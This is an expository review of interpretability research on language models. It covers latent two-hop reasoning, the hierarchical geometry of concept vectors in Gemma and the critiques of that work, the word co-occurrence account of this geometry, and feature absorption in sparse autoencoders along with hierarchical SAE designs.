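Models can, at least sometimes, infer an unstated intermediate item and use it to reach an answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B pairs such as Sydney and Canberra, which are linked by a country that the prompt never names. The model first formed a representation of the country and then used it to find the capital. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order. The intermediate item is already highly probable by layer 5, and the final answer becomes more probable in later layers.

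The results differ for newly learned facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included hundreds of similar questions with answers. Training Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in its lower layers and the second in higher ones didn't help.

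The same models could often combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Inferring that muffelets bark would also combine a new fact, "a muffelet is a dog", with an old one, "dogs bark". These results suggest that a model trained on the new fact could make this inference, although Balesni and colleagues didn't test categories.

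Model size also matters, but larger models still have the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat guessing on what may be the simplest two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said who else was born in the same year as each of them. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), the much larger DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered at least 94 per cent of two-step and three-step questions correctly with reasoning turned off, as long as the facts were in the prompt. When they had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy was 37 to 64 per cent for two steps and at most 12 per cent for four or more, although they had learned every fact involved.

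A model using only its memory to follow the 1969 network's three steps from "canary" to "breathes" would often fail, unless facts about common animals are far easier to chain than the encyclopedic facts in these tests. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) raises the possibility that a model stores the combined relation instead of working it out step by step. The model would then go straight from "canary" to "breathes", as Rumelhart's network does.

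## The WordNet hierarchy in Gemma's word vectors

A model that goes straight from "canary" to "breathes" could still arrange its words in the shape of a taxonomy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed an exact form for this arrangement. The vector for a specific concept equals the vector for a more general one plus an addition at right angles to it:

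$$v_{\text{bird}} = v_{\text{animal}} + d_{\text{bird}}, \qquad v_{\text{animal}} \cdot d_{\text{bird}} = 0$$

Suppose the vector for "animal" is (3, 0, 0), for "bird" (3, 2, 0) and for "fish" (3, 0, 2). The parts added to "animal", (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), are both perpendicular to it. The "bird" and "fish" vectors share the "animal" part, so the cosine between them is 9/13, or about 0.69.

Park and colleagues derived this pattern, hierarchical orthogonality, from a requirement on how concept vectors should affect a model's predictions. They tested it on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses with is-a links between them. They mainly used Google's Gemma 2B and found similar results for the nouns in LLaMA-3 8B.

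### From word odds to right angles

At its last layer, a language model has a vector $h$ for the text so far. Every token $y$ in its vocabulary also has a fixed output vector $g(y)$, and the probability of that token is proportional to $e^{h \cdot g(y)}$. The odds of one word against another therefore depend only on the difference between their output vectors:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{robin})}{P(\text{dog})} = h \cdot \big(g(\text{robin}) - g(\text{dog})\big)$$

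If an experimenter adds some vector $v$ to $h$, these log odds change by $v \cdot (g(\text{robin}) - g(\text{dog}))$, whatever the text was.

Now take a vector $v_{\text{animal}}$ that makes the model more likely to name an animal. Park and colleagues require it to leave the odds of a mammal against a bird unchanged, because otherwise it would stand for a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The same goes for any two animals, so the change in the log odds of "robin" against "dog" must be zero. That is possible only if $v_{\text{animal}}$ has the same product with both output vectors. Repeating the argument for every pair of animals, and for every pair of words that aren't animals, gives their Theorem 4:

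$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The constant $b$ is positive. The zero comes from a suitable choice of origin for the output vectors.

To get from equal products to right angles, one has to decide how to measure angles. Stretching the space of output vectors, and shrinking $h$ to compensate, changes the angles between words without changing a single prediction. Park and colleagues look for the stretch that makes independent concepts perpendicular, such as the language of the output and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate it by whitening:

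$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mu\big)$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector as the model stores it, $\mu$ is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the vectors vary in each direction and which directions vary together. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in all directions.

In this space, the vector that pushes the model from mammals to birds also describes how bird words typically differ from mammal words. Both are $v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$. Pushing towards "animal" must not change the odds of a bird against a mammal, and so

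$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}) = 0$$

Comparing birds with all other animals, instead of with mammals, shows that $v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ is perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. The argument also works lower in the hierarchy, so the step from "bird" to a kind of bird is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird". The vectors for sibling categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four), and the "animal" vector is perpendicular to that shape.

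The result depends heavily on whitening. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the average and left out the stretch, the right angles disappeared.

### Every bird equally a bird

By Theorem 4, if a perfect "bird" vector exists, the vectors for "robin" and "penguin" project equally on it. Pushing the model towards "bird" then multiplies the odds of "robin" and of "penguin" against "chair" by the same factor. The "bird" direction would therefore encode only membership, without the gradient of typicality that people show. The model could still assign "robin" a higher probability before the push because of other parts of the vectors, and the cosines could still differ because some output vectors are longer than others.

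Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce such exact vectors. They expect the projections of member words to scatter around $b$, with a spread that is small compared with $b$.

Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each concept with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They counted every word that WordNet lists anywhere below the concept, so "dog" is both a mammal word and an animal word. A variant of linear discriminant analysis then found a direction along which the projections of the concept's words had a high average and little spread. This method is biased against showing differences in typicality, because it favours directions along which all members have similar projections. To test the vectors on words not used to estimate them, they held back 30 per cent of each concept's words and scaled the projections so that the theory predicted 1 for members and 0 for other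 words. The held-back words averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they randomly reassigned the output vectors to words, the held-back words also projected near 0.

They also reported how much individual pairs of words depart from the theory. These are the average changes in log odds after adding the vector for a broad contrast, with the standard deviation across pairs:

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on the narrower contrast |
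|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well. Adding the first vector multiplied the odds of an animal against a plant by about 170 and left the average odds of a reptile against a mammal almost unchanged. The standard deviations fit less well. Exact vectors would leave the odds unchanged for every pair of one mammal and one reptile, but for a pair one standard deviation from the average, the odds changed by a factor of more than three.

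If mammals and reptiles vary equally, a spread of 1.22 between pairs means a spread of about 0.86 for single words, roughly a sixth of the gap between the average plant and the average animal. The true spread may be larger, because for this table Park and colleagues used vectors estimated from all the words, including the ones they measured.

This leftover variation could be noise or could contain the typicality that the theorem excludes. Park and colleagues didn't compare it with typicality ratings. The comparison would be fairly simple because Rosch's 1975 ratings cover hundreds of items, many with single-word names.

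The figures in the table follow from the output vectors alone. The change in log odds is the same for every text, so one can calculate it without running the model. The figures don't show how the earlier layers compute $h$, or whether those layers ever use an "animal" direction.

### Bleggs and rubes

To test for right angles, Park and colleagues calculated the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The cosines were close to 0 for nearly all concepts. But in a space with Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines moved far from 0, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result.

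Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that the same patterns appear where they shouldn't. They ran Park and colleagues' own code on new categories. In one set, made up of emotions, words for joy were spread around zero on the "sadness" axis, although joy is the opposite of sadness. Another set consisted of nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words. The first included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories gave the same right angles, triangles and tetrahedra as the animals did. Real animal categories also gave these patterns when random numbers replaced the trained output vectors.

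The example of joy and sadness is the weaker part of this objection. By Theorem 4, any word outside a category should have a projection of zero onto it, and words for joy are outside the category of words for sadness. The part about nonsense categories is much harder to answer, since no one would say that Gemma has a concept that covers toasters and penguins.

Golechha and colleagues explain the result with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, a to f. Whitening pushes output vectors apart as far as it can, and with at least as many dimensions as tokens it can make them all exactly perpendicular. Give each token its own axis and a length of 1. Then declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that d, e and f are "rubes", and give "a" the more specific name "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

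$$v_{\text{lant}} = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), \qquad v_{\text{blegg}} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0, 0\right)$$

The step from parent to child is $\left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, 0, 0, 0\right)$, and its product with the parent is

$$\tfrac29 - \tfrac19 - \tfrac19 = 0$$

The right angle is exact, although the hierarchy means nothing and the model never learned it.

The same toy case shows what happens with a wrong parent. For "rube", the vector is $\left(0, 0, 0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right)$. The step from there to "lant" has a length of $2/\sqrt3$, the "rube" vector has a length of $1/\sqrt3$, and their product is $-\tfrac13$, so the cosine is

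$$\frac{-1/3}{(2/\sqrt3)(1/\sqrt3)} = -0.5$$

A random parent therefore gives a cosine far from 0 even for a meaningless hierarchy. The check can only establish that the true parent's words include the child's words and the wrong parent's don't. The experimenter decided that before measuring anything, so the check can't show that a hierarchy is meaningful.

Plots of the words have a similar problem. A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post pointed out that mammal words help determine both the "animal" and "mammal" axes, so they would appear high on both even if the model didn't group mammals together.

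Park and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the cosines stayed near 0, which they attributed to the overlap between the parent's words and the child's. They then estimated each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the original ones.

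The sampling can produce a cosine of about −0.2 even if the words are unrelated in meaning. If the word vectors are perpendicular and each concept is the average of its words' vectors, the cosine is −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.19 when it has a third. With the original vectors, the cosine can stay near 0 only if the words left out of the sample resemble those in it, so the words of a WordNet category must have something in common in Gemma. The six-token case lacks this property, and so do nonsense categories, unless their words happen to be related.

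Even this doesn't establish that the parent is a natural category. An invented parent could contain all the words for birds and all the words for furniture, in equal numbers. If the average bird vector and the average furniture vector are perpendicular and equally long, the step from this parent to "bird" is still perpendicular to the parent. Words left out of the sample would also project correctly, because they resemble the other birds or the other furniture.

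The similarity between siblings is better evidence for the upper levels of the tree. Bird words and fish words don't overlap, so shared words can't make the vectors for "bird" and "fish" similar. In Gemma, siblings had similar vectors, as the shared "animal" part predicts. After shuffling, sibling vectors were almost perpendicular, while parent and child vectors were still similar. Park and colleagues note that overlap between vectors could make it hard for methods that look for one separate feature per concept, such as sparse autoencoders, to tell "animal", "mammal" and "bird" apart.

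Because whitening in many dimensions can itself make vectors nearly perpendicular, another approach is to study the departures from the right angle. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this for eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. The pairs of contrasts that remained correlated mostly involved related languages. Within each family, the languages formed the corners of a shape roughly perpendicular to the family's own direction, as the theory predicts, but closely related languages were nearer to each other. The same vectors can thus contain both the hierarchy and a graded similarity.

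### A tree in the word counts

If the words of a category resemble each other in Gemma, something in training must have caused it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that it comes from how often words appear near each other. Their theory is about Word2Vec, because there the connection between counts and vectors is well understood. They start from a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

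$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of finding each word on its own. The measure is 0 for two words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that. Training Word2Vec roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match these values.

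The theory assumes that $M_{ij}$ is always positive, depends only on the number of is-a links between the two words in WordNet, and gets smaller with every extra link. In the English Wikipedia, the averages fit these assumptions well. They fell by about 70 per cent per link, so "tree" is associated with "plant" much more strongly than with "organism". The theory leaves out the variation of individual word pairs around these averages.

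From these assumptions, Nava and Wyart derive the principal components of the vectors, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the words. Their first theorem shows that in a regular tree, where every category splits into two, each component can take one of two forms. It either gives the same score to all words at the same level, or contrasts the two branches below a single category and gives zero to everything else. According to the second theorem, the largest component gives every word a score of the same sign. The contrasts follow from broadest to narrowest, because the main contrast below a high category is always at least as large as the main contrast below a lower one.

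Their example has seven words. With the rate of decay they fitted to Wikipedia, the leading components come out as follows:

| Component | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything together | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 3.47 |
| plants against animals | 0 | + | − | + | + | − | − | 2.71 |
| flower against tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
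| bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

The contrast between plants and animals is larger because more words contribute to it. On average, "plant", "flower" and "tree" occur together more often than they occur with the animal words, and the same is true of the animal words, so all six add to the contrast. Only two words contribute to the contrast between birds and fish. The order, with broad distinctions first, is the same as in the deep linear network, but here it comes from counts of neighbouring words, with no list of properties.

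Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many small trees from WordNet. They removed words with more than one likely meaning, which left 11,735, and sampled trees of 15 words that split in two at each of three levels. Only 21 categories had enough words below them to form such trees, and each contributed up to 5,000 trees. For every tree, they measured how closely the first $k$ components of the actual vectors agreed with the first $k$ that the theory predicts. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and averages $k/15$ for random directions. Agreement was well above chance both for vectors built from the Wikipedia counts and for Gemma's output vectors, even though no data from Gemma was used to fit the theory.

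They compared these results with two kinds of shuffling. One reassigned vectors to words across the whole vocabulary. The other kept the same 15 vectors for each tree and changed only which vector belonged to which position. This second control preserves the number of dimensions, the lengths of the vectors and every cosine among them, so none of these can explain a difference between the real tree and the shuffled one. Agreement dropped under both. The second control is more informative than replacing the parent, because an invented hierarchy of bleggs and rubes would fail it. The six tokens in that hierarchy are perpendicular and equal in length, so shuffling them among positions would not reduce agreement.

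The pattern also held without whitening, unlike the right angles. Smaller trees of seven words could be built for 144 categories, and for most of these, agreement was still above the stricter control.

Nava and Wyart then built artificial word vectors from only the fitted curve and the distances in WordNet, and repeated Park and colleagues' measurement on them, with the 70 per cent samples. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent. The angle wasn't exactly 90 degrees, even though these vectors contained no noise. A tendency to talk about related things together is therefore enough to produce nearly right angles like Gemma's, without a mechanism for keeping "animal" separate from "bird".

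That result shows that word counts can produce this arrangement, but it does not show how Gemma's vectors acquired it. Gemma is a network with many layers that was trained to predict text, and no theorem yet connects this kind of training to the counts. Nava and Wyart somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that the arrangement may be useful for a model's function "but is not driven by it". The counts and the model's function could both favour the same arrangement, since a model that predicts text has to reproduce the text's statistics.

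Their account makes it likely that much of the tree in Gemma's output vectors reflects a tree in the text. People write about birds near other birds more often than near furniture, and WordNet's editors drew their categories along similar lines. This account, too, has trouble with typicality. If "robin" and "penguin" are the same number of links from "bird", the theory treats them as related to it in the same way. If writers mention birds together with robins more often than with penguins, that difference is part of the scatter the theory leaves out.

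### Inner layers and longer names

Output vectors belong only to the last step of the model's computation, and a concept such as "baseball player" doesn't have one because its name takes more than one token. Nava and Wyart also looked at the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, and found a much weaker form of the predicted pattern. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies the inner layers with a method designed for them, using names of any length.

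Sakata and colleagues gave four Llama and Qwen models prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" and recorded the vector at the end of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer and the vector for "Japan" in a later one. From many such pairs they estimated a linear map from child to parent. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction in the earlier layer that should mark things that are part of Japan. The hierarchies covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They tested each map on branches that they hadn't used to estimate it. For places, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania to estimate the map and Asia and Africa to test it. They also left out facts that the models hadn't learned.

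In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75 per cent of the time. When Sakata and colleagues randomly reassigned the parents at test time, accuracy was below 2 per cent in all four models. To find out whether the directions also affect the answers, they subtracted the old parent's direction at every layer and added a new parent's direction. The new parent then became more probable than the old one in 56 per cent of cases, and in almost none when they used random directions of the same length. This tests whether the model uses the directions much better than the calculation with output vectors does, because the remaining layers still process the altered vector.

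Reading a parent from the vectors was sometimes easier than changing the model's answer. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms found the right parent 80 per cent of the time but changed the answer only 12 per cent of the time. The model may make little use of these directions, or it may use the information in a form that a linear map does not capture.

The directions also differed between subjects. A map from one subject often worked fairly well for reading parents in another, but much less well for changing answers. Using a single map for all five subjects reduced the success rate for changing answers from 56 to 36 per cent. These models don't appear to have a single is-a direction that works equally well for dolphins and companies.

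Sakata and colleagues then tested whether changing the nearest category also changes more general ones. They pushed the model's representation of the town of Tiberias from Israel towards Morocco and asked the model separately about the town's country, region and continent. The model now preferred Morocco to Israel, Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. When the new country was on the same continent as the old one, the continent stayed the same in 85 per cent of cases.

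The success rates suggest that the model doesn't find the continent only by climbing from the new country, as Collins and Quillian's network would, although the result looks similar. Where all three answers should have changed, the country did so in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. If these rates cover the same places, the continent must have changed without the country in at least 33 per cent of them, which wouldn't happen if the model found the continent only through the country.

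Park and colleagues' geometry offers a simpler explanation. If the vector for "Morocco" contains a part for "Africa", pushing Tiberias towards Morocco also pushes it directly towards Africa. The "Africa" part may affect the answer more than the part specific to Morocco. On this explanation, the vector contains all the levels of the hierarchy, and the model can read each one without going through the others. Rumelhart's network similarly outputs that a canary is an animal without first classifying it as a bird.

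All these interventions change which category something belongs to, not what the model connects with the category, so they don't test inheritance. The geometry could help in designing a test that does, because it identifies an "animal" part that the vectors for canaries and salmon should share. But it doesn't predict the result, because the word vectors might form the same tree whether the model produces "breathes" from that shared part or learned the fact separately for each animal.

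## Sparse autoencoders and the missing general feature

Park and colleagues needed WordNet's list of animal words to find Gemma's "animal" vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a list. Researchers train it on the representations that a language model produces, then decide what each latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. An SAE can therefore find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which makes it attractive for cataloguing what a network represents. But it is weak on general concepts, because a latent that seems to stand for "bird" can fail to activate on penguins even when the model represents penguins as birds.

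### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE converts a representation $h$ into a list of activities $f$, one for each latent, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so a latent is either silent or positive. The $b$ terms are adjustable constants. In the standard version, training changes all these numbers to minimise

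$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and none of them would have to mean anything in particular. Top-K SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $K$ most active latents. For either kind, $L_0$ is the average number of active latents per token.

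Nothing in this training refers to hierarchy, and general latents tend to split into more specific ones as the dictionary grows, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that splits into latents such as "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting can account for much of a large dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) cites a study in which only a third of the latents in a doubled dictionary represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

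Splitting is fairly harmless if the pieces are easy to find. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens beginning with an uppercase "L", and anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both. Splitting becomes a problem when a general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the tokens it should cover.

### Why the "bird" latent skips penguins

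Suppose the model represents an ordinary bird by a direction $v$, and a penguin by $v + r$, where $r$ is whatever is special about penguins. Both directions have length 1 and they are perpendicular. A person would want one latent for each direction. But because every penguin is a bird, there is a cheaper arrangement:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder of "bird" | $v$ | $v - r$ |
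| Decoder of "bird" | $v$ | $v$ |
| Encoder of "penguin" | $r$ | $r$ |
| Decoder of "penguin" | $r$ | $v + r$ |
| Activities for another bird | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activities for a penguin | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the right-hand column, the "bird" latent's activity for a penguin is $(v - r) \cdot (v + r) = 1 - 1 = 0$. The "penguin" latent supplies the bird direction instead, so the reconstruction is still perfect. This is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent already covers.

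Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, 50 concern penguins and 200 concern other birds. Separate latents have a total activity of $200 + 2 \times 50 = 300$, while absorbing latents have a total of only $200 + 50 = 250$. Neither arrangement makes any errors, so the penalty on activity favors absorption. Some SAEs keep every decoder vector at length 1, so the "penguin" latent must be active at $\sqrt2$ to supply both directions. This raises the absorbing total to about 271, which is still less than 300.

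Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from no absorption (0) to full absorption (1). If $p_{10}$ is the share of inputs with only the general feature and $p_{11}$ the share with both, the charge per input is proportional to

$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11}$$

Every increase in $\delta$ lowers it, so there is no point on the way at which training would prefer to stop.

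They also trained a small SAE on invented data with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second, specific direction occurred only with the first, general one, absorption appeared and the other two latents were unaffected. Absorption was partial when the general direction varied in strength. Its latent still activated in the specific cases, but at about 0.2 instead of 1, and it did not activate when the direction was weak. Absorption was also partial when the specific direction occurred on its own 5 per cent of the time, with the general latent's activity falling to 0.67 when both directions were present.

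### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using a large public collection of SAEs. They tested features for the first letters of words because the correct answer is known for every token, and "short" always begins with S just as a penguin is always a bird. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that works on the model's own representations.

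No SAE's letter latents did as well as the probes. One SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much along that direction.

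They then removed latents one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter dropped. For "short", the latent for that word mattered far more than any other. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of that latent, removing the latent had no significant effect. So the model's representation of "short" contained the general direction, and the model used it to spell the word, even though the general latent was missing.

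Every SAE they tested on a language model showed absorption, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their rates are probably too low, because they counted only cases in which the main latents were all inactive and one other latent clearly took over. A later benchmark, SAEBench, uses a related score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates that score with a general latent that misses three cases out of ten. If other latents make up for all three, the score is 30 per cent.

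Newer measurements suggest that absorption can happen between concepts that merely overlap, not only when a specific latent takes over from a general one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEs of Gemma 2 2B on about 169,000 tokens. In one SAE, the latent closest to "starts with S" missed 682 tokens, and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st". That latent also responded to "estanding", which doesn't begin with S. Nearly all the latents that took over responded to many tokens that didn't begin with the relevant letter, about half on average, so they weren't subcategories of it.

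The size of the gap also depended on the SAE's sparsity. As $L_0$ grew, the probability of the general latent being active when the specific one was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. But at high $L_0$ the general latents also became active on unrelated things, so a higher probability isn't necessarily better.

### A different "absorption" in HiPACE

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a dictionary should represent a whole family, such as apples, bananas and pears, by a single shared direction. Each member has the vector $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the family's direction, $r_i$ is the member's own direction and $\alpha$ measures how much members differ from the family. If $k$ members are present at once, the representation is

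$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

They charge $\lambda$ for each active latent, however active it is. A dictionary with one latent per member reconstructs $x$ exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the family's latent pays $\lambda$ once but misses all the members' own directions, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The family's latent is cheaper when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ is less than $\lambda k$, so the boundary is

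$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three members present, the boundary $\lambda_c$ is 0.375. At a sparsity penalty of 0.3 per active latent, the loss is 0.90 with the members' latents and 1.05 with the family's latent, so the dictionary should keep the members' latents. At a penalty of 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the family's latent should replace them. With only one member present, there is no boundary, because the family's latent would add an error without reducing the number of active latents.

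*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for members that collapse into a shared direction, as when the "penguin" latent disappears into "bird". This is nearly the reverse of the usage in *A is for Absorption*, where the general latent loses cases to specific ones, so that "bird" stops firing on penguins. Each member's latent in the first dictionary already contains $v$, just as the "penguin" latent contained the bird direction. Chanin and colleagues would regard that dictionary as an extreme case of absorption, whereas *HiPACE* counts it as having none. Two papers that both report that sparsity causes absorption may therefore be describing different effects. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the difference and warn against combining results across the two meanings.

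On synthetic data, the formula predicted, to within 15 per cent, the point at which an SAE would change from member features to a family feature in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the algebra, because the check calculated its results from the formula's own assumptions. In a better test, which trained Top-K SAEs on such data, the change occurred within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings.

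They then turned to WordNet families in public SAEs of Pythia 160M. For each family they measured how well the decoder vectors matched the family's shared direction, and subtracted the average match to the members' own directions. A family with a higher boundary should have a smaller difference. These are the correlations, with family size held constant:

| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
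| 50 used to choose the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New ones (75 in layer 6, 41 in layer 11) | −0.605 | −0.914 |

Families of unrelated members didn't reproduce these correlations, so the measure reflects something about real categories. It is less clear how much the measure supports the formula. Nobody knows how many members are present in a typical text, so the estimated boundary uses family size in place of $k$. When size is held constant, the boundary varies only with $\alpha$. The correlations therefore show that the dictionary's representation of a family varies with how much its members differ, but they are barely a test of the factor $k/(k-1)$.

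This was also the second attempt. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had announced in advance that the boundary should correlate at −0.6 or lower with how often a single latent was the most active one across a family, but the correlation was +0.41. They attribute this mainly to family size, since one latent can more easily dominate a small family by chance. They then developed the decoder measure and fixed it before looking at the new families. That was the right response, but the evidence still comes from one small model.

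### Three ways to build the hierarchy in

If the sparsity charge rewards holes in general latents, a designer can change what training rewards. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, do this by making the first part of the dictionary work on its own. In their version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the representation without help, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

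$$\sum_{m} \|h - \hat h_{1 \ldots m}\|^2$$

Suppose "bird" is among the first 2,048 latents and "penguin" comes later. When the small dictionary reconstructs a penguin, its squared error is 2 if the "bird" latent is inactive, because all of $v + r$ is missing, and 1 if the latent is active, because only $r$ is missing. This extra error now counteracts what the full dictionary would gain if "bird" skipped penguins.

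At an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE, and one latent per letter was enough where the other SAE needed three. However, the reconstruction explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer. Another possible drawback is that the members drop out sooner as $\lambda$ rises. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues calculate that if the family's latent is always present, a member's latent is worth using only while $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$, which lowers the boundary in the earlier example from 0.375 to 0.25.

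Matryoshka training imposes very little taxonomic structure. The early latents are general in that they help reconstruct many inputs, which favours frequent concepts, and no latent has a designated parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each general latent its own small SAE with 16 or 64 specific latents. The small SAE runs only if the general latent is active and can use only one specific latent at a time. Its output is added to the general latent's, following the geometry Park and colleagues proposed, in which "corgi" is "dog" plus something more.

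On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this hierarchical SAE could match the reconstruction of a standard one with a quarter of the compute. It also had less absorption, and absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. To test how general its latents were, Muchane and colleagues took the eight most active latents at the end of a sentence and at the end of its translation, and counted those that appeared in only one of the two sets, out of a maximum of 16. The average fell from 9.8 with the standard SAE to 8.4 with the hierarchical one for English and French, and from 7.2 to 5.7 for French and Spanish. Even with the hierarchical SAE, on average more than half of the English latents were missing from the French set.

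The learned hierarchies often aren't taxonomies. A general latent for marriage has specific latents for engagement and divorce, although a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. Another general latent, for the San Francisco Bay Area, has a specific latent for Stanford, which isn't a kind of Bay Area. The design guarantees that the specific latent depends on the general one, but it doesn't determine whether the link means "is a", "is part of" or "comes up in the same conversation".

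Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that a parent and child latent can be linked even when their meanings are unrelated. Researchers usually identify a parent as a latent that is active whenever the child is. By this criterion, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was also weakly active on political words. Another latent, active on a fifth of all tokens and with no clear meaning, qualified as the parent of most of the others. Cao, Nhat and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder vector to help reconstruct the child's concept. To test this, they train a probe for the child and check whether both decoder vectors are among the five that match the probe best.

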